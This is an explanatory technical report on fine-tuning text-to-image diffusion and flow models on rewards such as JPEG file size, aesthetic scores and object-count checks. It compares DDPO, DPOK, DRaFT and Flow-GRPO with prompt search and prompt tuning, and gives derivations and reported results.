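# Fine-tuning generative models on a reward when a prompt cannot express the goal

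## What prompts, samplers and rewards do

Reward fine-tuning adapts a generative model, a program that has learned from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as images, text or molecules. A developer chooses a way to score the model's outputs, then trains the model further to raise that score, which is called the reward. The method became common with language models, and from 2023 on researchers applied it to text-to-image models, which turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The argument for it is roughly that some goals cannot be put into a prompt at all, that searching for a better prompt is slow when each sample takes a long time to compute, and that training on a reward avoids both problems. Whether that is right depends first on what a prompt does.

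### Captions and prompts

A text-to-image model learns from pictures with captions. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes an open collection of 5.85 billion such pairs, the kind of data used to train Stable Diffusion, the family of image generators in most of the experiments below. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025), the collectors crawled web pages and used each image's alt text, the short description that a page's author attaches to an image, as its caption. These descriptions were not written to train image generators. The collectors dropped captions of under five characters, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to discard about 90% of the pairs as poor matches.

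During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a picture and gives the noisy picture and its caption to a neural network, which has to predict the noise. If x₀ is the clean picture, ε the noise and c the caption, the network receives c and xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where αₜ and σₜ set the mixture at noise level t. Training reduces the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction. A caption such as "a red bicycle" helps with the prediction by narrowing down what the clean picture might show, so the network gradually learns which visual features go with which words.

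In most current systems, a separate language model converts the caption into vectors that condition the image generator. The language model may matter less than expected. In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained generators from scratch on about 100 million image-caption pairs and found that extra training on text alone did not improve the images. Their main measure compares generated and real images in bulk rather than checking individual prompts, but the result is consistent with the view that generators learn the link between words and pictures from captions.

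A trained model has a probability distribution over images, p(x | c), for every text c. A prompt selects one of these distributions, which favors images like those that appeared with similar words in the training data. The model has no step that reads the prompt as a list of requirements and checks each one, so words that seldom appeared with a visual property give the user little control over it. The form of the captions also matters. Merchant's group used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to recaption 19 million pictures with a fixed template of subject, setting, aesthetics and camera details. They fine-tuned two generators on these captions and, for comparison, on the same captions with the parts shuffled. The consistent order produced images that matched their prompts better, so some of the difficulty of prompting comes from the data, and better data can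 reduce it.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model makes a new picture by running the noising process backwards. A procedure called the sampler starts from pure random noise, the seed. At each step, the network takes the current noisy state, the prompt and the step number as input and predicts the noise. The sampler removes part of that noise. Many samplers then add a little fresh noise, which makes the next state a random draw from a bell curve. The network determines the centre of the curve, and the width is fixed in advance. The state after the last step is the finished picture. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, then decodes the result.

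Fifty steps is a typical setting. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) both use it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each step usually takes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, because exaggerating the difference between them (a trick called classifier-free guidance) gives much better pictures. One image therefore needs about a hundred network evaluations. The first paper reports a time of four seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, comparing a hundred wordings with ten pictures each would take more than an hour.

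Many newer image generators are flow models. A flow model learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed to move each noisy state toward a clean image. Its standard sampler starts from noise and follows this field to an image by solving an ordinary differential equation, adding no new noise along the way.

In that case the seed is the only source of randomness, so *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) writes the image as a deterministic function of the seed and the prompt, with the network's weights as parameters.

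### Two meanings of "prompt tuning"

People usually tune a prompt by rewording it, looking at the pictures and rewording it again. A program can do the same, using a language model to propose the wordings. This report calls this process *prompt search*. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem as finding, among all possible texts, the one whose images have the highest expected value to the user. The paper describes the manual version as inefficient trial and error, since users do not know how the model will interpret their words.

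In the research literature, *prompt tuning* has a narrower meaning, which goes back to *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). A model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An ordinary prompt can use only the vectors in the model's vocabulary. Prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of the input and adjusts their numbers by gradient descent, which moves each number in the direction that reduces the error, while the model's weights stay fixed. These extra vectors are called a soft prompt. They may start as the vectors of a written sentence, as *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) notes, but they can end up matching no word. A soft prompt of five vectors for a language model with 11 billion weights has 20,480 adjustable numbers.

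The same technique works for images. *IPGO* (Ye, Wedel and Zhang, 2025) adds vectors before and after those of the user's prompt and trains only the added vectors to raise a reward, keeping the text encoder and image generator frozen.

Whether prompting can reach a goal can depend on whether "prompting" means prompt search or prompt tuning. Prompt search needs only the model's outputs and produces text that a person can read. Prompt tuning needs the model's gradients, but it can reach inputs that no text produces.

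### The reward and three ways to raise it

A reward is a number r(x, c) that a program computes from an output x and often the prompt c. It can be as simple as a file size. It can also come from a model of human taste, such as the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images and scores images from 1 to 10. Other rewards check facts about the image. The GenEval benchmark, for example, uses an object detector to test whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions.

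Nearly all the work in this field shares one objective, the average reward over prompts and over the images that the model makes for them:

J = E[ r(x, c) ], with c drawn from a chosen set of prompts and x drawn from p(x | c).

Clark and colleagues write the image as sample(θ, c, z), where θ is the weights, c is the prompt and z is the seed (notation slightly simplified). Each of these inputs can be changed.

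Prompt search and prompt tuning change c. The reward must still compare the image with the user's original prompt, since otherwise the easiest way to get a high score is to switch to a prompt that is easier to satisfy. In Ye and colleagues' method, learned vectors alter the input, but the reward still refers to the original prompt.

Changing z means searching over seeds. The simplest method is best-of-N, which makes N images and keeps the one with the highest reward. Another optimises the seed by gradient, but Clark and colleagues point out that this has to start again for every new prompt. Other methods steer the sampler towards promising states during generation. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) describes the general aim of such methods as favouring outputs with high reward while staying close to the original model.

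Reward fine-tuning changes θ. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) describes how it differs in practice from best-of-N. Training takes a lot of compute once and adds none to generating each image afterwards, whereas best-of-N needs no training but takes about N times as much compute for every image.

### Changing the weights a little

Two devices keep reward fine-tuning cheap and restrained, and they turn up in many of the experiments.

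LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training far fewer numbers. If a layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W₀, LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. A developer can scale down BA to get a model between the original and the trained one, or merge it into W₀ so that generating an image takes the same computation as with the original model.

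The KL penalty supplies the restraint. A model that training pushes hard towards a reward tends to lose variety and to drift away from what it could do before. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the original model, and maximise

E[ r(x) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where p is the output distribution of the model in training, p₀ that of the original, and β the strength of the charge. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of p(x)/p₀(x). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows large when the new model often produces things that the original almost never did. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give the exact solution: the best p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). With β at 0.5, an image that scores one point more than another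 becomes about 7.4 times likelier relative to it than it was. An image that the original model could never produce stays at probability zero, however high its reward.

Training only approximates this ideal because p(x) is hard to compute for a finished image. Developers instead penalise differences at each sampling step, or differences between the old and new velocity fields. Passaro and colleagues object that such a penalty acts on the sampling path and only indirectly on the set of images produced. The formula does not include the model's weights, so a sampler that searches well enough could aim at the same distribution without any training. This is one reason training and sampling are close rivals.

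### Goals that are hard to put into a prompt

Talk of goals that a prompt "cannot express" runs together at least four different situations.

Sometimes a prompt fails because the training captions never mentioned the property. The standard example, from Black and colleagues, is file size. People rarely caption a picture with its size in kilobytes, so the model had little chance to learn how such captions relate to images. They conclude that a prompt cannot specify a file size. That is plausible for an exact size, though asking for a plain white background would presumably shrink the file somewhat.

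A user may also be able to recognise the right picture but not describe it, as is mostly the case with taste. Wen and colleagues give the example of a hiker who wants an icon for a club's app, types "an app icon for hiking" and can't put the rest into words. Their system shows the hiker sets of pictures and writes the prompt from the hiker's choices. In such a case the model may already respond correctly to all the necessary words, so the remaining problem is finding out which ones the user would want.

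A model can also fail on a very clear prompt. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, from the prompt "A cup left of an umbrella", and none passed their automatic check. (With no successes in 32 tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.) Training with a reward that checks positions pushes the model to comply, though the reward states the goal no better than the prompt does.

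Finally, some goals concern many outputs together, such as a requirement that half the doctors a model draws be women. No single picture can meet or break that target, so Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, compute their training signal on a whole batch of images and compare the batch with a target distribution that the user sets. The shared objective does not cover this case as it stands, because it averages the scores of separate images. If pictures of women scored even slightly higher than pictures of men, drawing only women would maximise the average.

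The three approaches suit these situations unequally. Prompt search and prompt tuning change the input and leave the model's weights alone. Search during sampling keeps the user's prompt and uses computation to try different seeds and sampling paths. Reward fine-tuning changes the model. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether any prompt, in words or in vectors, can reach the target, and whether training adds outputs the original model could not produce or makes rare ones common. They also disagree about how much computation each approach needs when a single sample takes dozens of steps, and whether a reward specifies the goal better than words do, given that somebody has to choose the reward too.

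## The case for training on a reward

The idea that a prompt cannot express some goals owes much to Black and colleagues, whose 2023 paper introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a way of training a diffusion model on a reward. They base their argument on the example of file size. Captions rarely mention a picture's file size, which in their view makes it "impossible to specify a desired file size via prompting". Yet a program can measure the file size of any picture by saving it as a JPEG and counting the kilobytes.

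"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" uses file size as a case study because it is easy to compute and, according to the paper, can't be controlled by prompt engineering or further training on captioned pictures. The method is intended for more important goals, such as the effectiveness of a drug. Every image is 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depends only on content. A JPEG is smaller when the picture has large smooth areas and larger when it has a lot of fine texture. One reward is the negative of the file size, which favours small files, and another is the file size itself, which favours large ones.

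### From one image to fifty steps

Training requires the gradient of the average reward J, which gives the direction in which to move the weights so that J rises. Ordinary JPEG software has no usable derivative, so a developer cannot trace the file size back through the picture to the weights. Policy-gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, need only the scores. They rest on the identity

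∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · ∇ log p(x₀ | c) ],

where x₀ is the finished image, c the prompt and ∇ the derivative with respect to the weights. (It follows from ∇p = p · ∇ log p.) In practice, a program draws images, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that the high-scoring ones become more likely.

The obstacle is the term p(x₀ | c), the probability that the model produces exactly this image. A sampler can arrive at the same picture along a vast number of paths through noisy states, and the probability of the picture adds up all of them:

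p(x₀ | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) dx₁ … dx_T.

Here x_T is the starting noise, and the product runs over the T steps of the sampler. With fifty steps and thousands of numbers in each noisy state, nobody can compute this integral.

Black's group avoided it by working with the path the sampler took. They treated sampling as a series of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is choosing the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the program scores the finished image. A path's total reward therefore equals the reward of its finished image, so maximising one maximises the other.

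The probability of a path is a product with one factor per step, and its logarithm is a sum. The starting noise does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The remaining terms are easy to compute, since each step is a draw from a bell curve with centre μ and width σₜ:

log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant.

This gives the policy gradient that DDPO uses:

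∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ].

Suppose that at step 20 the fresh noise nudges a picture of a hippo towards a plainer background, and the finished file is small. The update then moves the centre the network predicts at step 20 towards the state the sampler drew. If the file is large, the update moves the centre away from that state. Every step on a path receives the same credit, including steps that made no difference, so only averaging over many images separates the useful nudges from the rest. The derivation also assumes a sampler that adds noise at each step, because without noise there is no bell curve to differentiate.

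"Small" and "large" are relative, so Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt. They subtracted the mean from each new score and divided by the standard deviation. An image of a hippo is therefore compared only with other images of hippos, and an animal whose images compress badly does not distort the training.

### Using each image more than once

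The formula above holds only for images drawn with the current weights. After a single update the weights have changed, and the program has to generate a new batch. That is wasteful when every image takes fifty steps, so DDPO has a second version that reuses images by importance sampling. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio

ρₜ = p_new(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where p_old refers to the weights that generated the image and p_new to the weights now in training. If the new weights make a step twice as likely as the old ones did, that step counts double.

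The correction becomes unreliable once the two sets of weights drift apart. DDPO limits the drift by clipping, a device from proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With A for the normalised reward, training maximises

min( ρₜ · A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

at each step, where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. For a picture that scored well, this means that the incentive to make a step more likely disappears once ρₜ exceeds 1 + ε. For a picture that scored badly, the incentive to make it less likely disappears below 1 − ε. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, and remark that they needed a very small range by the standards of reinforcement learning.

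In each round of training, the program generated and scored 256 images, split them into four batches of 64, and made one update with each batch. The version without importance sampling made a single update with all 256. Training changed only the denoising network, not the text encoder or the decoder. The updates used the same classifier-free guidance as the sampler. When the group trained only the prediction made with the prompt, results deteriorated quickly after the first round, probably because the guidance strength no longer suited the changed network.

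### Reward-weighted regression

An easier way to train on a reward is to keep the ordinary training procedure and change the data. In reward-weighted regression, the model generates images, a program scores them, and the model trains on its own images as if they were captioned photographs, with more weight on the better ones. The weight of an image is

w = exp(k · r(x₀, c)) / Z,

where k sets how strongly the reward counts and Z rescales the weights. A cruder variant drops all but the top tenth of the images and treats those equally. Lee and colleagues had already used a single round of this procedure on a diffusion model, and repeating the cycle gives the multi-round version that Black's group compared with DDPO.

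The weights have the same exponential form as the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective in the previous section, but Black, in an article that accompanied the paper, points to two approximations in the method. First, weighting the log-likelihood by exponentiated rewards only approximately maximises the reward, even if the likelihood is exact. Second, the likelihood is not exact for a diffusion model, because the usual noise-prediction loss derives from a bound on the likelihood of the finished image. DDPO avoids both approximations by using the exact likelihood of each denoising step.

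DDPO reached higher rewards than both variants of reward-weighted regression on each of the first three tasks, for the same number of images scored. However, the methods also differed in how often they collected new images. Reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 images per round, against 256 for DDPO, so it learned from much staler data. When the group varied the number of images per round, collecting fewer at a time helped reward-weighted regression up to a point and then hurt it. No setting matched DDPO, so the frequency of sampling alone does not explain the gap.

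### What the model learned to do

These experiments date from 2023 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the two file-size tasks, the prompts named one of 398 animals, all the animal categories in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For a third task, which used the LAION aesthetic score as the reward, they named one of 45 common animals. The prompts had the form "a hippo" and mentioned neither size nor style, so all the changes in the pictures came from changes to the model's weights.

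When rewarded for smaller files, the model dropped the backgrounds and smoothed the animals. When rewarded for larger files, it added high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses poorly. When rewarded for a higher aesthetic score, it shifted from naturalistic pictures to drawings, and the examples in Black's article are mostly spare black-and-white line art. For the prompt "wolf", the mean aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images, while a method that steers the sampler without training reached 6.14. Longer training destroyed the content of the pictures, so the group chose its examples by hand from the last version before the decline.

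In a footnote, Black admits that the aesthetic scoring model "was not exactly… correct", because of a problem involving number formats on Google's processors and the image encoder. DDPO did maximise the score it received, so the error does not count against the training method, but it does make the scores a less certain guide to what people find attractive.

### A reward made from a description

File size and aesthetic score each come from a ready-made formula or model. Black and colleagues also wanted to reward images for showing what the prompt asks for, a more general goal, so they built a reward from two existing models. They gave each image to LLaVA, a vision-language model, with the question "what is happening in this image?" They then used a second model to compute BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, between LLaVA's answer and the original prompt. They used the recall version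 of the score, which measures how well the answer covers the content of the prompt, so leaving out a bicycle the prompt asked for lowers the score, but adding a tree has little effect.

The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. With training, the pictures matched these prompts much better. The improvement is more obvious in the sample images than in the scores, since a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in relevance. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, though the prompts didn't ask for this. The group guesses that animals doing human chores may appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily.

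One of the prompts was "a dolphin riding a bike", and the original model never drew it correctly. A policy gradient can only reinforce what the sampler produces. If every attempt fails in the same way, the scores are about the same, the normalised rewards are close to zero, and the weights hardly change. The scores would still vary somewhat, because BERTScore gives partial credit and LLaVA might recognise one dolphin more readily than another, but that variation would not favour pictures with the dolphin on a bicycle.

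Samples for the prompt still improved. Black and colleagues attribute this to the other prompts, because all of them share one set of weights and a success with another animal on a bike therefore changes how the network responds to "riding a bike" in general. Eventually a sample shows a dolphin on a bike, and its own reward can then reinforce that result. This explanation is an inference from the zero success rate at the start, as they do not report a run on the dolphin prompt alone. But it fits how the algorithm works, and it implies that a developer who wants a very rare result should also train on easier, related prompts.

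The effects also carried over to prompts outside the training set. The group tested the model trained for aesthetics on 38 new animals and on 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. Scores rose almost as much for the new animals as for the training animals, and less for the objects. The model trained to follow prompts also improved on new animals, objects and new activities, such as "a duck taking an exam", though the evidence for this is only sample pictures. Users of a trained model therefore get the benefit on new prompts without further search. Useful wording carries over too, since "line drawing" can follow the name of any animal. The result is therefore a stronger argument for training over methods that start afresh for every image than for training over prompt search.

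### DPOK and training on a single prompt

*DPOK* (2023), developed independently by a second group, also treats each denoising step as an action and follows the policy gradient, but adds a KL penalty. It applies the penalty at each step, and the sum of the divergences at those steps is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of finished images.

The DPOK experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA. The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human assessments of images and their prompts. The researchers used a policy gradient to train a separate model for each of four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on 20,000 reward-weighted images from the original model, the same number that the policy gradient used. The policy gradient scored higher on ImageReward for every prompt.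 Human raters also preferred its images for matching the prompt and for quality, while the weighted fine-tuning often produced over-saturated colours.

Black's group later used DDPO to train a single model on the same four prompts, without a KL penalty. The model scored higher than DPOK's published results, although the two experiments also differed in other settings.

In DPOK, the prompt states every goal. The original model responded to both "green" and "rabbit" but sometimes made the background green instead of the rabbit. DPOK is therefore good evidence that a reward can make a model follow prompts more closely, but it doesn't test goals that words fail to express. The same is true of DDPO's dolphins. Of the rewards in these two papers, only file size tests the claim that a prompt cannot state the goal.

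### Naming a property and shifting it

If captions rarely mention file size, then stating a size in the prompt, as in "a hippo, 40 kilobytes", probably has no systematic effect on the size of the file. Other words can still shift the size if they go with smaller files in the training data, even if nobody was thinking of file size when writing them. A prompt that shifts the average this way competes directly with fine-tuning in the file-size experiments, because they rewarded smaller or larger files without limit rather than asking for a particular size.

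The model's solutions suggest that such prompts exist. "Plain background, smooth surfaces, flat colours" describes most of what DDPO did to shrink its files, and people often write phrases like these in captions. Later work found similar solutions. *RL for Consistency Models* (2024), which repeats the file-size task on a faster kind of generator, reports that images of solid colour earn the highest reward. Clark and colleagues replaced file size with a differentiable reward, the error that JPEG compression introduces into an image. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) uses the same reward, and in its series of dolphin pictures the backgrounds grow smoother and fine detail disappears as training proceeds.

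There is also evidence that ordinary descriptions carry information about compressibility. In *CAT* (2025), a language model rated the complexity of images from 1 to 9 using only their descriptions. The ratings predicted compressibility better than existing measures did, though the compressor was a learned one rather than JPEG. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025), artists and laypeople wrote prompts for an image generator. Among the resulting pictures, a monochrome penguin on a plain background had the smallest compressed size and a densely textured green forest had the largest. The participants were not trying to control file size, and the pictures differ in subject as well as style, so the example shows only that file size depends on what people ask for.

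Black and colleagues compared DDPO with other training methods and, in one test, with guidance of the sampler, but they did not compare it with a search over prompts on the file-size task. That task has since become standard, yet nobody appears to have published the comparison. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) uses the task as an example of a reward without a derivative. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) trains on it, and the four rival methods in its experiments, including DDPO and DPOK, all change the weights. *Fast Direct* (2025) steers the sampler towards small files instead, but again compares the results with those of fine-tuned models.

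Comparisons between prompting and reward training have been closer on the aesthetic task. Clark's group tried a semi-automated prompt search that had access to the aesthetic reward. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to rewrite prompts and compared it with DDPO on the same image generator. They call their method's aesthetic quality competitive and found that DDPO's pictures converged on one style while theirs stayed varied. This result is weak because they show only a handful of scored pictures and give no averages. Aesthetic quality is also easier to prompt for than file size, because captions contain many words for style.

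Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) came closest to the missing experiment in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*. Even when a diffusion model makes a prediction "without a prompt", its input includes vectors that represent an empty text. The researchers adjusted these vectors while generating each image, without changing the weights or the user's prompt. File size has no derivative, so their program nudged the vectors in random directions, measured the effect on the estimated result, and used those measurements to update the vectors. It also drew several candidates for each next state and kept the best. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average file shrank from 81.5 to 33.7 kilobytes.

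Changing the input, with some help from search, can therefore shift file size substantially without mentioning it. But the average ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89, which suggests that many pictures had become worse or no longer matched their prompts. The adjusted vectors also need not correspond to any words, so the experiment on file size doesn't show how far a written prompt could go. Nor does it show whether training would do better for the same loss of quality, because it included no fine-tuned model.

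Training on a reward has an advantage over writing prompts by hand because it can find the trick, whereas the phrase "plain background, flat colours" is obvious only in hindsight. This defence of DDPO is weaker against an automated prompt search, which can also discover a trick from scores alone. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, gave a language model only earlier prompts and their scores. The model generated written guesses about what the reward might favour, wrote new prompts to match, and repeated the process. One of the four rewards imitated the tastes of individual users, which nobody had described to the model, and the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.69 within 160 prompts. When the search targeted one user's tastes, scores under other users' tastes rose by only about 0.02, so it had picked up something specific to that user.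 File size was not among the four rewards, but the same kind of search could run on it unchanged.

A fair test would start with DDPO's 398 animal prompts, give both methods the same number of scored images, and check that the animal is still recognisable. Without that check, the search could get the best score with "a blank white square", and training could drift towards a similar image because its file-size reward ignores the prompt. Written prompts would probably do well at making files smaller. Training may be better at making them larger, because DDPO exploited noise at the level of single pixels, which words like "intricate" or "grainy" control only loosely.

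The original argument still looks right about existing models when the goal is an exact file size. DDPO as tested does not solve that problem, because the trained model makes small files whether or not anyone asks for them. A developer could instead reward the model for matching the file size to a number in the prompt, which would teach it what the number means. It would be simpler to have a program measure each picture's file size and write it into the caption. Ordinary training on such captions might then let users request a file size in the prompt.

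## How later methods carry a reward into the weights

DDPO learns only from the finished picture's score. It makes a sampling path more likely when the picture scores well, but the score doesn't show which parts of the picture to change. Many rewards could supply that information. The LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, for example, are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change anywhere in the picture would affect the score. Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards this information. Their method, direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), passes it back through the sampler to the weights.

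### Differentiating through the sampler

In each round of DRaFT, the program draws a prompt and a seed, runs all fifty sampling steps and scores the result. It then backpropagates from the score through the reward model, the decoder and the sampling steps to get the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little in that direction. The method doesn't need the probability of each sampling step, so the sampler can be deterministic.

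Backpropagation normally keeps the intermediate results of every network evaluation in memory, which is impractical for fifty steps. DRaFT stores only the noisy state at the start of each step and recomputes the intermediate results during the backward pass. It also trains LoRA matrices instead of the full weights.

Going back through all fifty steps works, but not very well. Suppose one step turns the state xₜ into xₜ₋₁ = f(xₜ, θ, t), and let Jₜ be the matrix of derivatives of xₜ₋₁ with respect to xₜ. The chain rule gives

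dx₀/dθ = Σₜ J₁J₂…Jₜ₋₁ · ∂f(xₜ, θ, t)/∂θ.

The gradient term from the final sampling step, t = 1, contains no J, while the term from the first step, t = 50, contains 49 of them multiplied together. If each step magnified a small change by 10%, that product would magnify it more than a hundredfold, and the early steps would dominate the gradient.

The measurements by Clark and colleagues fit this explanation, though they have not proved that this must happen. The gradient grew longer as they included more steps, and beyond 30 steps it was almost perpendicular to the gradient from the final step alone. Capping its length helped a great deal when they included 50 steps but made almost no difference when they included only one.

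DRaFT-K addresses this problem by treating the state K steps before the end as a constant, so the gradient covers only the last K steps. In tests on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model that predicts which of two pictures people would choose for the same prompt, the average score was 0.303 with K = 50, 0.343 with K = 10, 0.350 with K = 5 and 0.347 with K = 1. A single step did nearly as well as five and took less computation.

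The last step only cleans up a nearly finished picture, but training on it alone is enough, probably because all the steps share the same weights. When the researchers applied the trained LoRA matrices only during the last few steps of sampling, the pictures hardly changed, and a substantial change took at least 10 to 20 steps. Training on the final step had therefore altered what the network does much earlier. It changed content as well as style. After a longer training run on a mixture of rewards, Stable Diffusion drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, up from less than half the time before training.

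An earlier method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), also differentiates through a single network evaluation. It stops the sampler at a random point in the last 20 of the 50 steps, has the network predict the clean picture in one jump, and scores the prediction. DRaFT scores the finished picture instead, so the two methods would be the same if ReFL always stopped at the last step.

DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, adds a small amount of fresh noise to each finished picture, at the level of the last sampling step, and has the network remove it. It does this twice with different noise and sums the reward gradients, which averages out some of the randomness. This adds about 10% more computation, because generating the picture already takes fifty steps. Training was about twice as fast as with plain DRaFT-1.

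These results are from 2023 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Clark and colleagues reported that their method learned more than 200 times as fast as DDPO on the aesthetic score, using DDPO's 45 animal prompts. On HPSv2, DRaFT-LV raised the average score from 0.2695 to 0.3536, compared with 0.3427 for ReFL. Much of that gain was specific to the reward model used in training. Training on PickScore, a different model of human preferences, raised the HPSv2 average to only 0.2870, about a fifth of the improvement.

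### Making a deterministic sampler random

Some rewards have no useful derivative. GenEval's checks depend on whether a detector finds, say, four giraffes, and changing a pixel slightly usually doesn't change the count. Policy gradients are still the obvious choice for these rewards, but they can't be applied directly to flow models. A flow model's standard sampler adds no noise after the seed, so its steps lack the probabilities that policy gradients need, and the sampler explores little.

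Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise to the sampler in a way that preserves its overall output. In their flow model, a noisy state is a mixture xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ of a clean picture x₀ and pure noise x₁, with t running from 1 down to 0 during sampling. The network predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. With h for the length of a step, the ordinary sampler computes

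xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·v.

The new sampler computes

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·[ v + (σₜ²/2t)·(xₜ + (1 − t)v) ] + σₜ√h·ε,

where ε is fresh noise and σₜ controls how much of it enters.

Substituting the definitions of xₜ and v into xₜ + (1 − t)v, the expression in the long bracket, leaves x₁, so this expression is the network's estimate of the noise in the current state. The sampler removes a little more of that noise than usual and replaces it with the same amount of new noise. The noise in xₜ has variance t². To a first approximation, the extra removal lowers the variance by σₜ²h, and the new noise adds σₜ²h back. In the limit of very small steps, the distribution of pictures stays the same, although a given seed no longer leads to one particular picture.

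Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, as in DDPO, so the program can compute how likely any step was. The constant a in σₜ = a√(t/(1 − t)) sets the amount of noise. On a text-rendering task, training was slow at a = 0.1 and much faster at 0.7. Raising a to 1 brought no further benefit, and still more noise ruined the pictures, so every reward was zero and training failed.

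### Comparing images within a group

The "GRPO" in the method's name stands for group relative policy optimization, an algorithm from language-model training. A common alternative trains a second network to predict the average reward, so that the program can tell whether an output did better or worse than expected. GRPO saves the memory for that network by generating a group of outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with each other. If image i has reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

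Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues set the reward to 1 − |n − m|/m, where m is the number of objects in the prompt and n the number the detector finds. In the example below, the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and the group has four images. Their mean reward is 0.75. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.375, so the standard deviation is √(0.375/4) ≈ 0.306.

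| Giraffes in the image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

(Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes a standard deviation. The advantages then come to 0.71, 0.71, 0 and −1.41.)

The update makes every step on the paths to the first two images more likely and every step on the path to the last one less likely. The image with three giraffes has no effect because its reward is average for the group, even though the image is wrong. If a group later in training contained three correct images and one with three giraffes, the same mistake would have an advantage of −1.73. If all four images have the same reward, there is nothing to learn from, whether they are all right or all wrong. In practice, each prompt has a group of 24 images.

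The quantity to maximise is an average over the images in the group and the steps of their paths:

min( ρₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

The first part is the clipped objective from DDPO, where ε is now the clipping range. The second part is the KL penalty, applied at every step. Because the two bell curves at a step have the same width, the penalty equals a known factor times ‖v_θ − v_ref‖², the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and original networks predict.

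Clipping limits the size of a single update, while the penalty limits the total drift from the original model. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if the program generates new images after every update, ρₜ is always 1 and clipping has no effect. In that case, only the penalty restrains the model.

With this method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval. Training without the penalty also reached 0.95, but it lowered an automatic measure of image quality on a separate set of varied prompts from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, that measure fell only to 4.01, though training took longer.

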